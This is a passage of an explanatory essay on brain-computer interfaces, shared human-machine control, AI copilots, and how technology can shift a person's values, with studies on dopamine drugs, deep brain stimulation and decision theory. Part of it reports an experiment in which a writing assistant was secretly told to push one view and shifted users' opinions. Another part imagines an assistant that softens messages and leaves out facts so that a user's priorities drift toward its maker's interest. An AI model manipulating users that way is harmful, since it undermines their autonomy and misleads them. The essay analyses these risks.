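Not all of these answers were simply mistakes, though. In the conflict trials two hands moved differently, and he may have been answering about the one he saw. Even when both hands did the opposite of what he intended, his command had started the movement and the computer had only changed which movement it was. He couldn't express with a yes or no that he had caused the timing but not the direction.

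The stimulation also affected his brain signals. Before his hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Afterwards, it looked more like the movement the stimulator had produced. Finding out what he had been trying to do would therefore require the recording from before the movement.

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied the same man for about 35 hours over 12 sessions. He closed his hand on a ball whenever he felt the urge, and a tone followed 300 milliseconds later. He then used a clock on a screen to report when he had intended to move, when he had moved or when he had heard the tone. The researchers removed one element at a time:

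- Without an intention, the stimulator closed his hand at an arbitrary moment. He placed the movement about 170 milliseconds later than when he had intended it.
- Without a movement, the stimulator stayed off although he had tried to close his hand. He placed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier.
- Without a tone, the times he gave for his intention and movement did not reliably change.

Intention and movement therefore seemed closer together in time when both occurred. He dated his movements almost half a second too early, so only the differences between conditions mean much. The result is also open to the same doubt as ordinary binding, since an intention followed by the intended movement looks like cause and effect. The experiment did not include the case most relevant to Mara, in which a machine independently moves her hand just as she intends the same movement.

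Comparing a prediction with feedback can't be the whole explanation either. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 210 of the trials in which sight and touch had conflicted. About a quarter of a second before the hand moved, a rhythm of roughly eight cycles a second in the man's motor cortex tended to be at one point in its cycle if he later said yes, and near the opposite point if he said no. The strength of the rhythm made no difference. So his answer depended partly on the state of his brain before there was any feedback to compare. Bertoni and colleagues think the rhythm carries the brain's predictions, but their evidence is a correlation, since they did not alter the rhythm to see whether his answers changed.

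All three studies rely on this one man, who had used the implant for years and had little feeling in his fingers. He may have learned to recognise particular patterns of stimulation. Bertoni and colleagues also found a link between brain rhythms before movement and ratings of agency in healthy volunteers wearing electrode caps. This supports their result, but nobody has repeated the reversed hand movements in a second implanted patient. The percentages in the table show that such errors can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often Mara would make them.

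### Blending two commands

The man's hand either did what he commanded or did the opposite. Assistive devices more often mix the two sources of control. Software guesses what the user is trying to do, works out its own command, and blends it with the user's:

**command = (1 − *a*) × user + *a* × machine**

The user has full control when *a* is 0, and the machine does when *a* is 1. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), *a* rises with the software's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. Researchers still use the formula, for example in *BlenDAgger* (2026), where a robot learns from movements that blend its own commands with a person's corrections.

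Suppose Mara wants a cup straight ahead of her. Her brain signal is weak and noisy, so the implant reads it as 2 centimetres a second forward and 2 to the right. The software predicts that she wants the cup and generates its own command of 10 centimetres a second straight forward.

| *a* | Speed forward | Speed to the right | Off course by | Machine's share of the forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
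| 0 | 2 | 2 | 45° | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9° | 83% |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 3° | 95% |

When *a* is 0.5, the two commands have equal weight, but the machine supplies five of the six centimetres a second because its command is much stronger. Mara sees her arm go where she wanted. If the comparator model is right, she will probably feel that she moved it.

Now suppose the software wrongly guesses that she wants her phone, which is on the left, and commands the arm to move that way at 10 centimetres a second. With *a* at 0.8, her arm moves left at 7.6 centimetres a second. To stop the sideways movement, she would have to produce a signal of 40 centimetres a second to the right, 20 times what the implant was reading. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* limits *a* to 0.8 so that the user always has some control, but that may not be enough to stop the arm. Her resistance should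 make the software less confident and so lower *a*. Whether she can stop the arm in time depends on how quickly that happens.

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that choosing *a* is usually the hard part, because it depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the machine is. *SAPS* (2026), which lets a person steer a robot that already has its own trained policy, includes a rule that sets *a* by how closely the two commands agree. This is sensible because the machine gives way when the person objects, but it also means that the machine has the most control when the two agree, which is when the person is least likely to notice its influence.

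In the same system, the robot has full control whenever the person gives no input. Under a rule like that, a lack of input from Mara would count as permission. She might be happy with the movement, but she might also be tired, or the implant might have missed her signal.

A blend can even produce a movement that neither side commanded. If Mara steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, the average goes straight into it. Mara could truthfully say that she didn't steer into the vase, and the machine's records would show that it didn't either. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that two safe commands can combine into an unsafe path, and tests in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such paths near obstacles.

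Users care how much control they have. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, but users preferred more control. In another design, the machine uses the person's input to choose its own command, and only that command moves the robot. According to *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), people are less comfortable with this design even though it works better in some situations.

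### AI copilots

In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024), Lee, Lee and colleagues at UCLA combined a brain-computer interface with an AI copilot that infers the user's goal. They tested it on three healthy people and a man whose legs were paralysed. Participants wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp, which gives a much noisier signal than an implant. They had to move a cursor to one of eight small targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot was given the targets' positions but not which one the person had been told to reach, so it had to infer this from the cursor's movements. It added 0.3 of its own velocity to 0.6 of the user's, a variant of the formula in which the weights do not add up to 1.

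The copilot about doubled the rate at which the healthy participants hit targets. The journal version appeared in 2025, and Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the paralysed man improved almost fourfold. Most of the gain came at the end of the movement, where the copilot helped participants stop after they had done much of the steering themselves. They did not first touch the target significantly sooner, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

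A second copilot used a camera to help people pick up coloured blocks with a robotic arm and put them on coloured crosses. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the paralysed man failed all 32 trials without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. His successes depended on the copilot, but they also depended on him, because the copilot had no information about which block he had been asked to move. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of such a success was his.

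The failures are harder to attribute to either the man or the copilot. The copilot picked up any block within about 2.5 centimetres of the arm, including the wrong one. If the man steered too close to a blue block on his way to a yellow one, the copilot grasped the blue block without a command from him.

Lee and colleagues report speed and accuracy but no ratings of how much control participants felt they had. They warn that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández was more confident in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), saying that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". This fairly describes the goals, since participants chose the target and the copilot had to follow. If he also meant that participants felt in control or could easily have overruled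 the copilot, the study doesn't show this. Fernández himself notes that it had only one patient and did not use everyday tasks. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says the team hopes to help people "regain some independence", which future studies could measure by asking them.

Casey Harrell's speech implant provides better evidence of authorship than a feeling does, because he could read each sentence and compare it with what he had meant to say. An arm movement is over before anyone can check it this way. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell produced 183,060 sentences at home and marked 92% as at least mostly correct.

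### Acting and deciding with a computer

The copilot studies don't show whether sharing control with a computer feels different from sharing it with a person. To test this, Woolford and Suzuki seated pairs of people on either side of a screen, with each person holding a motorised arm. Sometimes a participant moved a cursor alone. At other times the cursor sat halfway between the participant's position and that of the other person or a computer, as if *a* were 0.5. The motors pulled the participant's hand towards the shared cursor, so the participant could feel any disagreement. Participants pressed a virtual button, heard a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. Each participant did 180 trials.

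Binding was no stronger with a human partner than with a computer or alone. Participants who reported more agency also showed more binding when paired with a human, but not when paired with the computer. Movements in the human pairs also suggested that one partner was leading and the other following. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well someone can predict the movement. The comparison with felt agency is fairly crude because participants rated their agency only once per condition, at the end of the session.

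The measures gave different results in an earlier experiment they describe, in which pairs of people triggered tones together. Followers showed about as much binding as leaders but reported less responsibility for the tones, so a researcher who looked only at binding would have concluded that both felt like authors.

Generative AI can influence people's decisions before they move. Kong divides agency into three levels, which are making a decision, carrying out the movement and causing the result. Most experiments study the last two. Suppose Mara's AI suggests telling her brother that she is too busy to visit, and she presses "send". She moved her own finger and the message went out as she expected, so there was no mismatch of the kind the comparator model describes. Whether the decision was hers depends on how she came to it, which is a question for theories of what makes a choice one's own.

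Kong's paper proposes a framework and ways to test it, but does not measure how people feel about decisions they make with AI. It cites an experiment that suggests such feelings could easily be mistaken. Participants reported a similar sense of agency whether they believed that a movement or a particular thought of theirs had triggered a tone. If believing that a thought had an effect is enough to make people feel responsible for that effect, an AI suggestion that resembled something Mara had been thinking might make her feel that she had made the decision.

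### Responsibility for shared actions

Suppose Mara shares control of her arm with software, and the arm knocks hot tea over her brother. She could sincerely say "I did it" about a movement the software produced, or "It wasn't me" about one she commanded, so neither statement should settle who is to blame.

The implant's records would be better evidence. They could include the command the implant read from Mara's brain, the machine's own command and the value of *a*, and investigators could calculate where the arm would have gone if either command had been different. But the "user" part of the formula is the software's estimate of what she was trying to do. In the sessions with the paralysed man, the software closed his hand in only 89.2% of the trials in which the researchers asked him to close it. If the implant had missed a last-second attempt by Mara to pull back, the records would wrongly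 indicate that she hadn't tried.

Even a perfect record of who caused the movement would not be enough to determine who was responsible. A driver is responsible for a car, though the engine provides nearly all the power, because the driver can steer and brake and knows roughly what the car will do. Mara would bear more of the blame if she had known that the arm tended to swerve and had used it near hot tea anyway. She would bear less if *a* was so high that she couldn't have stopped the arm, and whoever set *a*, or decided that silence should count as permission, would bear more. Likewise, she can deserve praise for deciding to make her brother tea even if the machine carried the cup.

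The feeling of control is still worth protecting. People want it, and the paralysed man's implant decoded his commands more accurately when he could feel his hand carrying them out. Dutta argues that designers should preserve users' sense that "I did that" rather than "the system did that". This is good advice when the user did perform the action. But if designers produced the feeling regardless of what the machine had done, Mara would lose one of the few ways she might notice that her arm was doing something she had not intended. A safer design would make the arm vibrate whenever the machine's command differed sharply from hers. She might find this annoying, and on some days it would make her feel less in control than she was.

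## How altering cognition alters values

A vibrating arm could warn Mara that the machine's command differed from hers. But it would not vibrate if her implant had changed what she wanted, because the two commands would then match. Technology could change her values by altering what she finds rewarding, what she notices and can imagine, how well she reasons, or which suggestions she sees every day. The best evidence from humans concerns rewards and suggestions.

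### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement, motivation and the pursuit of rewards. Doctors often treat the stiffness and tremor with dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating.

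*Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) covers 411 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. At the start, 306 of them had no impulse control disorder. Within five years, an estimated 51.5% of those in this group who ever took a dopamine agonist developed one, compared with 12.4% of those who never took the drug. Only 46 people never took it, according to NEJM Clinician, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

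Surveys that question patients only once find lower rates because they miss disorders that have ended or not yet begun. In an international survey of 3,090 patients reported by MDedge, 17% of those on agonists had a disorder, compared with 7% of the others. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found corresponding rates of 15.4% and 6.9% among 470 patients in Luxembourg.

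Nobody assigned these patients to the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But in Corvol's data the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped, which is good evidence that the drugs cause them. Parkinson's disease is also not the whole explanation. Doctors prescribe agonists for pituitary tumours too, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of a disorder were 2.39 times as high in people taking agonists for these tumours as in people not taking them. Most of the studies it combined were small one-time surveys with a serious risk of bias.

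A desire can grow stronger without the person's values changing. A patient who gambles and wishes he could stop has kept his old values but lost some control over his behaviour. Another patient, who now thinks gambling is the best part of his week and sees nothing wrong with it, has changed what he cares about. The studies count both men as having a disorder, so we can't learn from them how often the drugs change values. They do show that a chemical can greatly alter what people pursue without giving them a new reason to pursue it. If an implant made praise at work much more rewarding for Mara, she might see less of her brother without deciding that he mattered less.

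### Personality after deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to structures deep in the brain. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that this might affect more than movement, because the stimulation could spread from the targeted circuits to adjacent ones involved in emotion, motivation and self-restraint. Some patients have developed hypersexuality and others have become more apathetic, as Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*.

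Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists had built a large literature on very few primary studies. They have since warned that unfounded fears could lead patients to refuse a useful treatment. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied that the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not reveal whether stimulation directly causes personality change. For example, if some patients become bolder and others more timid, the average can stay the same.

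Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion change after the operation. But most of the studies were too small to detect modest effects, and only one was a randomised trial. Medication also complicates the comparison, because doctors often reduce patients' dopamine drugs after successful surgery, and the reduction can cause apathy.

In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) used a method well suited to studying values. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness or humour. The patient and a care partner rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and again six and twelve months later. At six months, 4 of the 49 patients reported a meaningful decline in at least one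 characteristic, and 23 reported a meaningful increase. The partners' ratings were similar, with declines in 4 patients and increases in 21.

This study judged patients by what they had valued before the operation, so its results are reassuring about whether they kept their values. But it had no comparison group, and its main measure would have missed a completely new desire, such as an urge to gamble.

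Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found much more change when they asked 17 patients and their relatives to look back, typically about four years after treatment began. Twelve patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives said the patient had become less emotionally stable. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of stimulation, because the researchers counted a trait as changed even if a single item tipped the balance of answers, and because four years of a progressive disease can itself change people. Patients tended to think they had become more agreeable, while relatives tended to think the patients had become less agreeable, which bears on whether Mara could judge herself.

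Serious changes happen, but case reports make them seem more common than they are. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* also concludes that changes in personality and identity are "not the norm" and are usually mild and temporary. The drug evidence is therefore a stronger reason for caution about altering motivation than the electrode evidence.

### Changing what a person notices and imagines

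Mara's priorities could also shift even if her reward system were unchanged. Suppose an implant filters out distractions while she works, including her brother's restless tapping, which she used to recognize as a sign of anxiety. She would still say that his distress matters as much as ever, but she would notice it and respond to it less often. After several years of hardly worrying about him, she might come to care less. An AI that selected her memories could have a similar effect.

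Imagination can bring new concerns as well as weaken old ones. If an upgrade let Mara picture the lives of flood victims abroad as vividly as she pictures her brother's, she might begin to give them time and money. Her sympathy would work as it always had, but it would now extend to people who had never seemed real to her.

Changing what occupies someone's mind can also help them act on the values they already have. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts they struggle to dismiss. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, stimulation that suppresses these thoughts can give patients the mental clarity to behave more as they want to.

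If Mara's doctors relied on a questionnaire about how much her brother mattered to her, they could miss the filter's effect for years. They would also need to test whether she still noticed when he was upset.

### Reasoning better

Better reasoning can expose conflicts among a person's commitments. Suppose Mara accepts all of these:

1. Suffering matters equally, whoever is suffering.
2. People should spend their free time where it relieves the most suffering.
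3. Mara should spend her Sundays with her brother, although she could relieve more suffering by volunteering at a hospital.

Her claims can't all be true. An upgrade might help her see this, but logic alone would not tell her which one to give up. If she is most certain about how she spends her Sundays, she will reject the second claim and conclude that people have special duties to their families. If she is most certain about the general principles, she will go to the hospital. Two women who reasoned equally well could therefore end up with opposite priorities.

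This makes it difficult to know whether reasoning alone has changed her mind. The upgrade might also make simple, general principles more attractive to her. She would experience that as insight, even though the engineers had changed how much weight she gave to different kinds of consideration. To distinguish better reasoning from this change in weighting, they could test whether she had become better at finding mistakes in arguments for conclusions she liked as well as for those she disliked.

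### Suggestions that shift opinions

An AI can influence what people think without touching their brains. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue to some participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad.

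People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in their posts. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant that criticized social media moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across millions of users.

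Laziness does not fully explain the results, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's side. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Mara would therefore find it hardest to notice an assistant's slant when it exaggerated something she already believed.

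The participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, so its arguments probably did not win them over gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. In Mara's case, this might work as follows:

1. She types "Sorry, I", and the AI offers "can't make it on Sunday".
2. She accepts the words because they are polite and close enough to the truth.
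3. The AI learns from her choice and offers the same excuse sooner the next week.
4. After a few months, she thinks of herself as someone who is busy on Sundays, and plans accordingly.

The experiment tested only the early part of such a process. It used a deliberately strong slant and one topic, chosen because few people have firm views on it. Zhao cites the result as a shift that persisted after the interaction ended, but Jakesch and colleagues measured it only in the same short session. Mara's devotion to her brother would presumably be harder to change than an opinion about social media, but an assistant she used every day would have many more chances to change it.

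Zhao also acknowledges that such findings may reflect a loss of skill, and proposes a test. If the person and the AI together perform at least as well as the person once did alone, the ability has moved to the AI and has not been lost. This test is sensible for arithmetic or planning, but it doesn't work for values, because somebody first has to decide what counts as performing well. For example, Mara and her AI might organise her week very well but around the wrong priorities.

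### How small changes add up

Suppose Mara's priorities lie on a scale from −1, where her work always comes first, to +1, where her brother always does. She starts at 0.5, and each day something moves her by 0.01.

If the direction of each step is random, most of the steps cancel out. After *n* independent steps of size *s*, the typical distance from the start is *s* × √*n*. For 100 steps that is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, so she will probably finish near 0.4 or 0.6. If every step is towards work, the distance is *s* × *n*, or 1.0, and she finishes at −0.5 with her priorities reversed, although the steps were the same size as in the random case.

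Even a slight bias matters in the long run. Suppose 55% of the steps are towards work and 45% towards her brother. After 100 steps, the bias has moved her by 0.1 on average, about as far as chance typically would, so someone who checked her then would probably find nothing suspicious. After 1,000 steps, the bias has moved her by 1.0 on average, while chance would typically move her by only about 0.3.

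Asking Mara to approve each step would not protect her. Suppose every version of her accepts a successor who differs by up to 0.05 but would reject one who differs by more than 0.3. If every step is towards work, each day's Mara approves of the next day's, yet the original Mara would reject every version from the 31st day onwards, because approval, unlike identity, isn't transitive. A clinic that asked for her signature every morning could therefore collect 100 signatures for a change she would have refused on the first day.

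Real values probably don't move this freely, because other people and old habits pull them back. Suppose her brother's complaints and her own guilt undo 10% of her shift every day. A daily push of 0.01 then moves her no further than 0.1, where the daily correction is also 0.01. If the correction falls to 1%, she keeps moving until she has shifted by 1.0. An AI that softened her brother's messages before she read them could therefore do as much damage as one that pushed her ten times as hard.

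Somebody also has to notice a change before it can be corrected, and this can take years even when the change is dramatic. According to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, researchers first published the link between dopamine agonists and impulse control disorders in 2006, several years after doctors began prescribing the newer agonists. Few patients mention the problem unless somebody asks.

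### Telling growth from drift

Suppose that over two years Mara goes from visiting her brother every day to once a month. Her AI has shown her that he cooks for himself when she is away, and she has concluded that her constant help was holding him back. She has also stopped wondering how he is. The AI's maker sells it to employers and earns more when she works longer hours. Has she grown, or have her values drifted?

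Learning new facts is not enough to make the change growth. She learned that her brother cooks for himself, which is true and relevant to how much help he needs. But the AI did not mention that he rings a helpline most nights, so she was still misled. New facts are not necessary for growth either, since a person can come to appreciate a friend's patience without discovering anything new about him.

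One could instead ask whether she reasoned well. She wants her brother to flourish, and he flourishes with less help, so she should help him less. If the premises are true, this is a good argument for visiting him less often. But it gives her no reason to stop wondering how he is, since it changes only how she acts on her concern for him, and she could help him less and still worry about him. The change in her behaviour might therefore be growth, while the indifference looks like drift.

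Mara approves of everything that has happened, but her approval is harder to use because her standards may have changed too. Where possible, she could remove the influence and ask herself again whether she approves. Patients can come off a dopamine agonist and then judge what they did while taking it. Mara could likewise spend three months without the AI and see whether she began to miss her brother. This would not work if surgeons had replaced the relevant brain tissue.

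Removing an influence on someone's thinking doesn't show whether they judge better with it or without it, though. If doctors switched off a brain stimulator that was relieving a patient's obsessive-compulsive disorder, the intrusive thoughts might return, and few people would then trust the patient's judgment more.

Another possible way to tell growth from drift is to check whether an outside party, such as the AI's maker, profits from the change. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that an AI connected to a brain interface could steer people towards choices that benefit third parties before those people notice any influence. They propose building duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality into such systems, like those that doctors and lawyers owe. Some researchers in adaptive brain stimulation have similar worries. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in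 Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, one feared that somebody might manipulate a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously".

An outside interest is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that Mara's values have drifted. Her brother has an interest in her staying devoted to him, but he may still be right that she should. Drift can also happen when nobody stands to gain. Doctors who prescribed dopamine agonists did not want their patients to gamble, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may be biased towards an opinion by accident. A duty of loyalty would also leave open whether the AI should be loyal to the Mara who visited every day or the Mara who has stopped wondering.

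The best test, which combines these criteria, is whether the original Mara would have accepted each step if she had known all the relevant facts, including the calls to the helpline and the maker's profits. She might have accepted fewer visits, perhaps with a phone call every evening. She would hardly have accepted the indifference, because nothing she could have learned about her brother's cooking would have justified it.

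### Why fixing values would also be a loss

Mara could try to prevent drift by having her implant hold her values as they are. But people without implants change their values too, often for the better. Parenthood, friendship and grief can teach people to care about things they used to ignore. If Mara had fixed her values at 20, she might never have learned to respect her brother's wish for independence.

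Her present values may also already be distorted. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers. For some of them, the treatment restored the person the patient had been before the illness. That review also notes that the illness had harmed patients' personalities and sense of self. A device that kept these patients' values and dispositions fixed from the day of surgery would have preserved some of the effects of the disease.

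Mara's present values are the only ones she has to judge by, and they give her a strong reason to make sure her brother is cared for. Someone could cite this as a reason to lock in her values, but she could provide for him by putting money in a trust, without making herself incapable of changing her mind.

Everyone changes, but the drift calculation gives some reason to worry more when an AI is involved. Family, colleagues, books and chance events usually pull a person in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out. A single assistant that is present all day could push the same way every time, and the same model could be pushing millions of other people that way too. Some ordinary influences, such as a cult or an all-consuming job, are just as one-sided, and people are right to worry about those as well.

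Mara could let her values change while keeping a record of where they began. If they moved more than 0.3 from that starting point, the AI could show her the full history of the change and invite her brother to comment on it. Her original values could not veto the change, but she would at least know how far she had moved from them.

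## Whether one can rationally consent to a change of values

Nobody asks for drift, but a person might knowingly choose a change of values. Suppose a clinic offers Mara an implant that would let her follow several lines of thought at once, and tells her in advance that it will change what she cares about. Most people who have it become absorbed in abstract work and less attached to their families. Nobody hides anything from her or pressures her. She can certainly sign the consent form, but it is less clear that she could have good reasons to.

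### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that the usual way of deciding rationally fails for choices like this. Her argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, concerns experiences that are transformative in two ways. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. For example, someone who had spent her life in a black-and-white room could read everything about colour and still not know what it is like to see red. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences. Paul's main example of both is becoming a parent.

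Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul's argument against using it here runs as follows:

1. To choose this way, a person has to assign a value to every outcome.
2. In personal choices, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for that person.
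3. Before a transformative experience, the person cannot know what it would be like.
4. So the person cannot assign the value, and the calculation lacks an input.

The change in preferences creates a second difficulty. Even if Mara knew exactly what life with the implant would be like, she would value that life differently now than afterwards, and would still have to decide which valuation to use.

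Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Mara can answer that from her present preferences, because she knows how curious she is. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this ignores the missing value. What life with the implant would be like also matters to Mara, and deciding on curiosity alone is no better than deciding on beauty alone. Curiosity is also little help if she has to choose between two implants. And her brother could reasonably complain if she risked her attachment to him to find out what would happen.

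The philosopher Agnes Callard prefers to think of changes in values as aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate wine begins with only a vague idea of what is good about it, and acts on provisional reasons that become clearer as she learns. This account fits skills acquired over years much better than an operation completed in a morning.

### Evidence from other people

The main objection to Paul is that other people's experience can supply the missing value. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. Other people's enjoyment would make it rational to look.

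Pettigrew shows how to do the calculation when parents' reports are mixed. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no reason to think they are unusual can use these percentages as the probabilities of their own reaction. The expected value is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. They can calculate this number, which the theory requires, without knowing what parenthood is like.

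Paul replies that someone who decides like this is alienated from the decision, because they have let statistics about strangers replace their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about the person's own values, so using them differs from deferring to public opinion on a moral question, which means setting aside one's own view altogether.

Sarah Moss makes a more practical objection. She thinks rational decisions should rest on probabilities that a person knows, and a general statistic may not give someone knowledge about their own case. Suppose 80% of people with the implant are glad they had it, but hardly any of them were caring for a disabled relative, as Mara is. Mara can't assume that she has an 80% chance of being glad.

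Testimony therefore does much to solve the first difficulty, provided enough people like Mara have already had the implant, but it helps much less with the second. The people who report that they are happy have already had their values changed. Mara can use their reports to help predict what she would think afterwards, but she can't learn from them how much that opinion should count now.

### Enhancements that are hard to imagine

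Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to enhancement:

1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough relevant information about the outcome.
2. Nobody can get enough of that information before a transformative experience.
3. Some enhancements would be transformative experiences.

They conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to make a rational, informed choice to enhance oneself. They compare the problem to a game show in which a contestant must pick the box with more money, knowing only that one box is orange and fluffy and the other is purple and shiny. They think the most likely real cases are extreme ones, such as joining several minds together or extending a person's empathy to all of humanity.

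Lyreskog and McKeown's conclusion applies only to people who choose an enhancement because they expect it to serve their own values best. Someone who simply wanted to explore could still choose one rationally. They also oppose banning such enhancements, since societies let people have children and travel to the Moon.

They treat the second premise as true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on whether a given enhancement leaves people with too little information. Their discussion of astronauts suggests that this is a matter of degree. Many astronauts say that seeing the Earth from space profoundly changed their outlook, but Buzz Aldrin came back without a sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. A trainee who reads these accounts still doesn't know what the view is like, but does know that coming home can be hard. The first people to receive a new implant would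 have no such accounts to read.

Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that refusing can be rational because people already know their present lives, though they accept that this is disputable. If Mara could not put a value on life with the implant, she could not know that her present life was better, so her ignorance alone would give her no reason to prefer either option. A stronger reason to wait is that she can accept the implant later but may be unable to undo it.

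Tubig and Klein, in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, report early findings from interviews with people at risk of dementia who had a close relative with the disease. Participants watched short videos about imaginary implants, including one that would make their short-term memory better than it had ever been. They could discuss the ethics of such devices, and some compared them to pacemakers or science fiction, but several struggled to picture themselves using one. One participant welcomed the idea of regaining the abilities they had at 20, but said of going beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like."

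Tubig and Klein consider whether the videos gave too little information, or whether enhancement may be a transformative experience that no amount of information could convey. They take the second possibility seriously, but the interviews don't show which explanation is right. It would help to give some participants far more detail and see whether they still had the same trouble.

They also argue that testimony remains useful even if the second explanation is right. People who have watched a relative lose words know how much confidence and independence can be lost too, so they can speak with authority about what a treatment might restore. People with unusual abilities can also warn others about them. A woman known as AJ, who remembered her past in extraordinary detail, found it a burden and compared it to "a running movie that never stops". Her description can't make anyone else feel what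 she felt, but it gives them a very good reason to ask whether a memory implant can be turned off.

### Giving weight to past and future selves

Pettigrew has a proposal for the second difficulty. He treats a person who is making a choice as if she were deciding for a group whose members disagree, the group being her own past, present and future selves. She should choose the option with the highest value of *V*:

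**V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × (Σᵢ αₛᵢ × uₛᵢ)**

- *a* is an option, such as accepting the implant.
- *s* is one way Mara's life and the world could go, including how her values would develop.
- *P(s | a)* is how probable the present Mara thinks *s* would be if she chose *a*.
- *i* numbers the selves that Mara has at different times in *s*.
- *uₛᵢ* is the utility of *s* for self *i*, or how highly that self rates *s* as a whole.
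- *αₛᵢ* is the weight that the present Mara gives to self *i*. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each *s*.
- Σ means adding up the results, over every *s* or every *i*.

The formula averages the selves' values but uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew reasons that everyone in a group wants accurate beliefs, so nobody can complain if the person deciding uses her own best estimate, though they could if she counted only her own values.

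Suppose Mara now rates life with the implant at 40 and life without it at 60. If she accepts, she will later rate life with it at 90. For simplicity, assume she is certain of these numbers and leaves out her past selves. Refusing would not change her values, so refusal scores 60 whatever the weights are. If her future self has weight *w*, the implant scores 40 × (1 − *w*) + 90 × *w*, which is 40 + 50*w*. This is higher than 60 only if *w* is more than 0.4.

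| Weight on the future self | Implant | Refusal | Mara should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 | Do either |
| 0.6 | 70 | 60 | Accept |

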